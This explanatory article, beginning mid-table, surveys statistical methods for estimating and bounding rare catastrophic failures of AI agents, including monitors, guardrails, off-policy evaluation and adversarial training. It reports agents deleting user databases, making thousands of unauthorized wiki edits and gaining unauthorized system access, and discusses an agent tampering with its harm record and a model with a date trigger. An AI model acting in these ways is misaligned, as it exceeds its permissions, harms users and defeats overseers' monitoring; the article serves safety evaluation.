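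| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100 | 99% |

In the last row, the flagged rate is 101 per million, about a hundred times the true rate. If a new model doubled the true rate, the flagged rate would rise only to 102 per million. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 800 million responses from each model, compared with 12 million with perfect labels.

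Subtracting the expected false flags doesn't solve this. The evaluator would have to know the false-flag rate to within 1 percent of its value just to reduce the error to the size of the true rate. That would require counting about 10,000 false flags, which means checking 100 million responses known to be harmless.

Having people review the flagged responses works better, since 101 per million is few enough to check. This removes false flags but doesn't recover cases the grader missed. If the grader misses half of the real cases, a million unflagged responses contain an average of 0.5, far too few to find by spot checks.

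OpenAI runs a similar monitor on its employees' use of coding agents. AiNews reports that the monitor had checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. For ten million runs, that would be 1 alert per 10,000 runs, a rate the grader in the table would produce even if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI therefore has people review the alerts. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported on their own, which is some evidence that it misses few cases, although employees can report only what they notice.

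### Incidents without a number of runs

Public reports of AI failures usually leave out how many runs went well. Forlini reported six incidents of misbehaving agents in September 2026 (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four others a month later (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Without the number of runs, we can't tell whether those ten incidents amount to a rate of 1 in 10,000 (ten in 100,000 runs) or 1 in 100 million (ten in a billion). The developers' reports in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also leave out the number of sessions.

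The count of failures is also incomplete. OpenAI rated two of the October incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how the company also chose not to publish a case in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, saying it resembled incidents already disclosed. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there, which could count as one failure or as thousands. In late September, Parekh (2026, *AI*) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

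Comparing models by their incident counts is just as unreliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 incidents from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. The difference could reflect how the models behave, how much people used them, how closely Anthropic looked for incidents or how much it chose to publish.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 test runs, which suggests a rate of about 1 in 47,000.

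Even this figure is hard to use. The scan covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed another set that also had access. In August, a search of that set found a fourth incident, from January. Counting it with the other three would mean adding that set of runs to the 141,000. The runs were also cybersecurity tests, in which the models had instructions to break into systems, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Since runs in the same misconfigured environment share a cause, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

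Incidents are still useful for replay. An evaluator can restore the situation just before a failure in a sandbox, run the new model from there many times, and estimate how often it would repeat the mistake. If it does so in 2 percent of attempts, such situations add 2 percent times their frequency to its overall failure rate. That frequency has to be estimated from a complete log, including runs without incidents.

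## Approving or vetoing an action on a tail estimate

The estimates so far measure how often a policy's runs end in catastrophe, averaged over the situations it meets. A supervisor often has to judge a single proposed action instead, such as whether the agent may issue this command on this table now. That decision depends on the chance of a catastrophe *given the situation and the action*, and the policy's average can be a poor estimate of that chance.

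The new database agent from the earlier example wipes a table in 1 in 10,000 runs. If its risky command wipes only tables with a broken backup, nearly all its actions are harmless and a few are certain to cause disaster. Approving the agent based on its average wipe rate would allow those few actions, while rejecting it would also block all the harmless ones.

### Where the log runs out

Once the action is fixed, the estimate doesn't need an importance weight for it, because the immediate result of a command doesn't depend on which agent issued it. Estimating harm that depends on the agent's later steps still requires weights for those steps. But the estimate can use only logged uses of the same action in comparable situations. The log of 100,000 runs contains about 1,000 uses of the risky command. Suppose none of them caused a catastrophe.

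| Uses that count as comparable | Number | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Tables of similar size | 100 | 3% |
| Similar size and workload | 10 | 26% |
| Similar size and workload, broken backup | 1 | 95% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

The first row looks reassuring only because it averages together uses with and without the one condition that matters. The fourth row describes the right situation, but it contains only one use, which provides almost no evidence about that situation.

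### A threshold for approval

A cautious rule approves an action only if the upper confidence limit on its risk is below a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies such a rule for a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The limit comes from competing theories of how the world works, each with a probability based on the data so far. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction φ of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if the chance of harm under any theory it kept is above the threshold.

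For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the risk of a deletion under them is 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.6, respectively. With φ = 0.05, the guardrail drops the third theory, and the limit is 0.02. With φ = 0.005, it keeps all three, and the limit is 0.6. The probability-weighted average is about 0.008, so a threshold of 0.01 would approve the deletion if applied to the average and block it if applied to either limit.

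With 95 percent probability, the limit holds at all times if the true theory is on the list and φ is below 0.05 times that theory's initial probability. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a task with ten actions in which too high a reward sets off an explosion. The task had 1,024 equally probable theories, so the guarantee requires φ to be below about 1 in 20,000. With φ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent earned little reward. With φ near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At large values of φ, the limit was still above the true risk for most actions. But it was usually too low for actions with a 50 percent chance of harm, so a limit that holds for most actions can still fail for the dangerous ones.

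The threshold should depend on the stakes. If the risky command saves $5 of work and a wiped table costs $50,000, the expected loss equals the saving at a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that thinks one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million faultless miles. Its threshold is 1 in 100 million per mile, and by the 3/n rule it would have to drive 300 million miles without such an accident to show that the car meets that threshold.

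If a log contains no catastrophes, certifying that a policy's risk is below 1 in a million takes 3 million runs times the largest weight, or 30 million runs for the database agent. Certifying one action takes 3 million comparable uses. A threshold of 1 in a million is one-fifth the rate of the rarest behavior OpenAI expects its log replay to measure, but it is still not strict for an agent that acts often. If an agent takes 100,000 approved actions a day, each with a risk of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent per day.

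Even with a 95 percent limit, more than 5 percent of approved actions can be unsafe. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 different actions, of which 100 are harmless and 900 have a risk just above the threshold. Each has just enough logged uses to be approved if its record is clean. The rule approves all 100 harmless actions and about 45 of the others, so nearly a third of the approvals are wrong.

### What a veto costs

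At a true risk of 1 in 1,000, each use of the $5 command loses $45 on average, while vetoing a harmless use loses only $5. But if 100 harmless requests arrive for every dangerous one, vetoing every request gives up $500 to save $45. The comparison changes if one loss could end the company, because later savings could not make up for it.

A rule that vetoes every unfamiliar action limits the new agent to actions the old agent took often. The new agent improves on the old one mostly where it acts differently, and those actions have the fewest logged uses. The evidence about them doesn't improve with time, because a blocked action produces no outcome to record. Blocking can also be unsafe. If a disk is full, vetoing both archiving and deleting may crash the server. The explosion task left this risk out, because an episode ended when the guardrail had blocked every action.

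An untried action may bring high rewards forever or ruin everything, and without further assumptions an agent can't tell which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem and proposes that the agent ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations instead of trying the action or giving it up.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The rate of questions and the agent's extra risk relative to the mentor both fall to zero over time if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must come from a class that is simple enough to learn, and the agent must be able to transfer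 advice between similar situations with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between them.

The 2025 paper extends this to earning high rewards in an environment that never resets. Its bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)) after T steps, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With eight features, halving the bound takes about 260,000 times as many steps. The agent also inherits the mentor's mistakes, which matters when a proposed action is new to the mentor too.

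### Picking the safest-looking candidate

Developers rarely evaluate just one policy. Suppose they train ten candidates, each as dangerous as the new database agent but with a different risky command, so that different logged runs bear on each. Every candidate has a 37 percent chance of showing no catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them looks clean is

1 − 0.63^10 = 99 percent,

so choosing the lowest estimate nearly always yields an estimate of zero, although all ten candidates are equally dangerous. If they shared one risky command, the same runs would bear on all of them, and the chance would stay at 37 percent.

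Selection also makes upper limits less reliable. A candidate with a true risk of 3 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of a clean log, which is the error rate that the 3W/n rule allows. With ten such candidates, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets a limit that is too low. The earlier remedy, dividing the permitted error among the candidates, raises the 3 in the formula to 5.3 for ten candidates and to 16.8 for a million. This works only if the candidates were chosen without using the log on which they are evaluated.

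An optimizer breaks that condition when it builds a policy from the log, and it can also exploit errors that aren't due to chance. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates placing refugees in cities, with outcomes arranged so that no policy could beat random assignment. A standard method, which optimizes placements with a learned model and then evaluates them with a model, still reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Using separate data for the two models doesn't reliably help, because both can be wrong in the same direction. One common cause is regularization, which reduces overfitting by pulling a model's estimates toward zero where data are scarce.

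When the model estimates risk, this pull makes unfamiliar actions look safe. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 commands never appear in the log, wipe a table once in 100 uses, and earn slightly more than the rest. If the model estimates their risk as zero, an agent trained for reward under a risk limit will learn to favor them. Bengio and colleagues list such loopholes as an open problem. They also discuss an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as recording works, the data fit the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" equally well and give no reason to prefer the first.

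Fresh data remove the part of the error that comes from chance. In a second log of the same size, the chosen candidate again has only a 37 percent chance of showing no catastrophes. If it fails and the developers try the runner-up on the same log, the selection effect starts to return. Bastani and colleagues recommend reweighting held-out data from randomized decisions, which stays valid after optimization, but only for actions that the randomization included. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), by the same three researchers, optimizes a policy partly for its chance of passing a later test on separate data. For catastrophes, such a test should use the upper limit, because counting logged catastrophes would favor policies with little data in the log.

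Even running the candidates again may not provide enough runs to rank them. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid by random testing, and 36 never fell in those tests. When they focused the tests on difficult starting positions, they chose a version more than three times as robust as the one they chose by random testing.

The remaining remedy is a penalty for missing overlap: choose the candidate with the lowest *upper limit* on its risk. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) explains the logic for rewards, and for risks it becomes

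true risk of the choice ≤ its upper limit ≤ upper limit of the best candidate.

If the truly safest candidate has a limit of 4 in 100,000, the chosen candidate's risk is at most that, however poorly the log covers the others. This way of choosing works best when a good candidate resembles the old agent, as *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) confirms for its own estimator.

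*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) gives a lower bound on the average reward that doesn't require a maximum weight. If harmless runs score 1 and catastrophic ones score 0, subtracting this lower bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the catastrophe probability. Actions that were never logged then count as catastrophes. But the upper bound is loose, like other estimates that subtract the share of harmless runs from 1, and counting never-logged actions as catastrophes brings back the problem of vetoing everything unfamiliar.

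### Classifying actions instead of estimating returns

An early method for choosing among candidates avoided return estimates altogether. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, by Irpan and colleagues at Google, dates from 2019 and deals with tasks that end in success or failure. It treats a policy as a classifier that should separate actions after which success is still possible from those after which even a perfect policy would fail. These labels belong to the action and the situation, so they are the same for every candidate. If a run has T steps, then

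success rate ≥ 1 − T × (ε + c),

where ε is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first unrecoverable mistake, and c is the largest chance that bad luck does the same damage after a sound action. With 20 steps, ε = 0.001 and c = 0.0005, the policy succeeds at least 97 percent of the time.

A log doesn't show which action doomed a failed run. But every action in a successful run must have left success possible, so the method uses those as positive examples and treats all other actions as unlabeled. One version scores a candidate by

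average Q over steps of successful runs − average Q over all logged steps,

where Q is the candidate's own rating of an action. It needs neither importance weights nor a model of the environment, but it does need a log with a broad range of actions.

The researchers scored 15 robot-grasping models on 4,000 logged attempts by a real robot. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' actual success rates, which ranged from 17 to 91 percent. The method did worse when chance affected outcomes more. In a small decision-tree task, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.18 when the environment replaced 60 percent of the actions with random ones. The scores also rank policies without estimating ε. Keeping the probability of failure over 20 steps below 1 in a million would require ε + c to be below 1 in 20 million, which is far smaller than any difference in the grasping test.

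### Screening for risk or ruling out the worst case

Tail estimates are more dependable for rejecting a candidate than for approving one. A candidate ten times as dangerous as the new database agent, with the same weights, would show ten catastrophes on average in the log of 100,000 runs. Its chance of showing none is about 1 in 22,000. Screening can also take little compute when the evaluator can sample from an altered copy of a model, as Angell and colleagues did. They argue that rare failures are bound to occur when people query models billions of times a day. If a developer can tolerate some rate of these failures, it can use their estimated probabilities to decide which to fix first. A probability of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 harmful answers per billion queries.

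The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, starts from a stricter requirement. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His model includes an *oracle*, a judge that can recognize a catastrophic transcript, including an invented one. The agent can't consult the oracle while it is acting, so the work takes place before each real run:

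1. Search all possible environments for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript.
2. If there is one, add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and search again.
3. Start the real run only when the search finds nothing.

This procedure doesn't depend on how often a situation occurs, so it needs neither importance weights nor a logged disaster. But the search takes exponential time. Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second system trained to find failures, but writes that this has serious problems and probably can't work alone. If the adversary finds no failures, that is evidence of safety but not proof, as with a log that contains no disasters.

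A reader commenting on the post points out another demanding assumption, that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the oracle judged only outcomes, this assumption would fail whenever the environment could cause a disaster regardless of the agent's actions. The oracle therefore has to judge whether the decision was bad given what the agent could have known. For advanced systems, Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the agent.

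Adversarial training, which trains a system on the failures that adversaries find, has been tried in practice. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a filter trained to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, using failures that people found with a special search tool. The filter's threshold could be set very conservatively. A veto does little harm in that setting because the text generator can propose another continuation, but an agent with a full disk may have no alternative to propose.

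The case for worst-case methods is strongest when the danger depends on a condition that has not yet occurred. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No log from before 2032 contains the failure, and once 2032 arrives, the failure is no longer rare. An adversary that doesn't try that date would miss it too.

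Hilton's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), therefore combines the two approaches. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one. The evidence would come from the model's internal computations instead of its record. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists this kind of estimation among its research priorities as a way to detect worst-case behavior. Christiano contributed to ARC's work on it, and in *Returning to ARC* he says he now aims to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment.

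The experiments are still far from the task of approving an agent's action. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. The tests used models with one to four layers, and the researchers specified the input distribution in advance.
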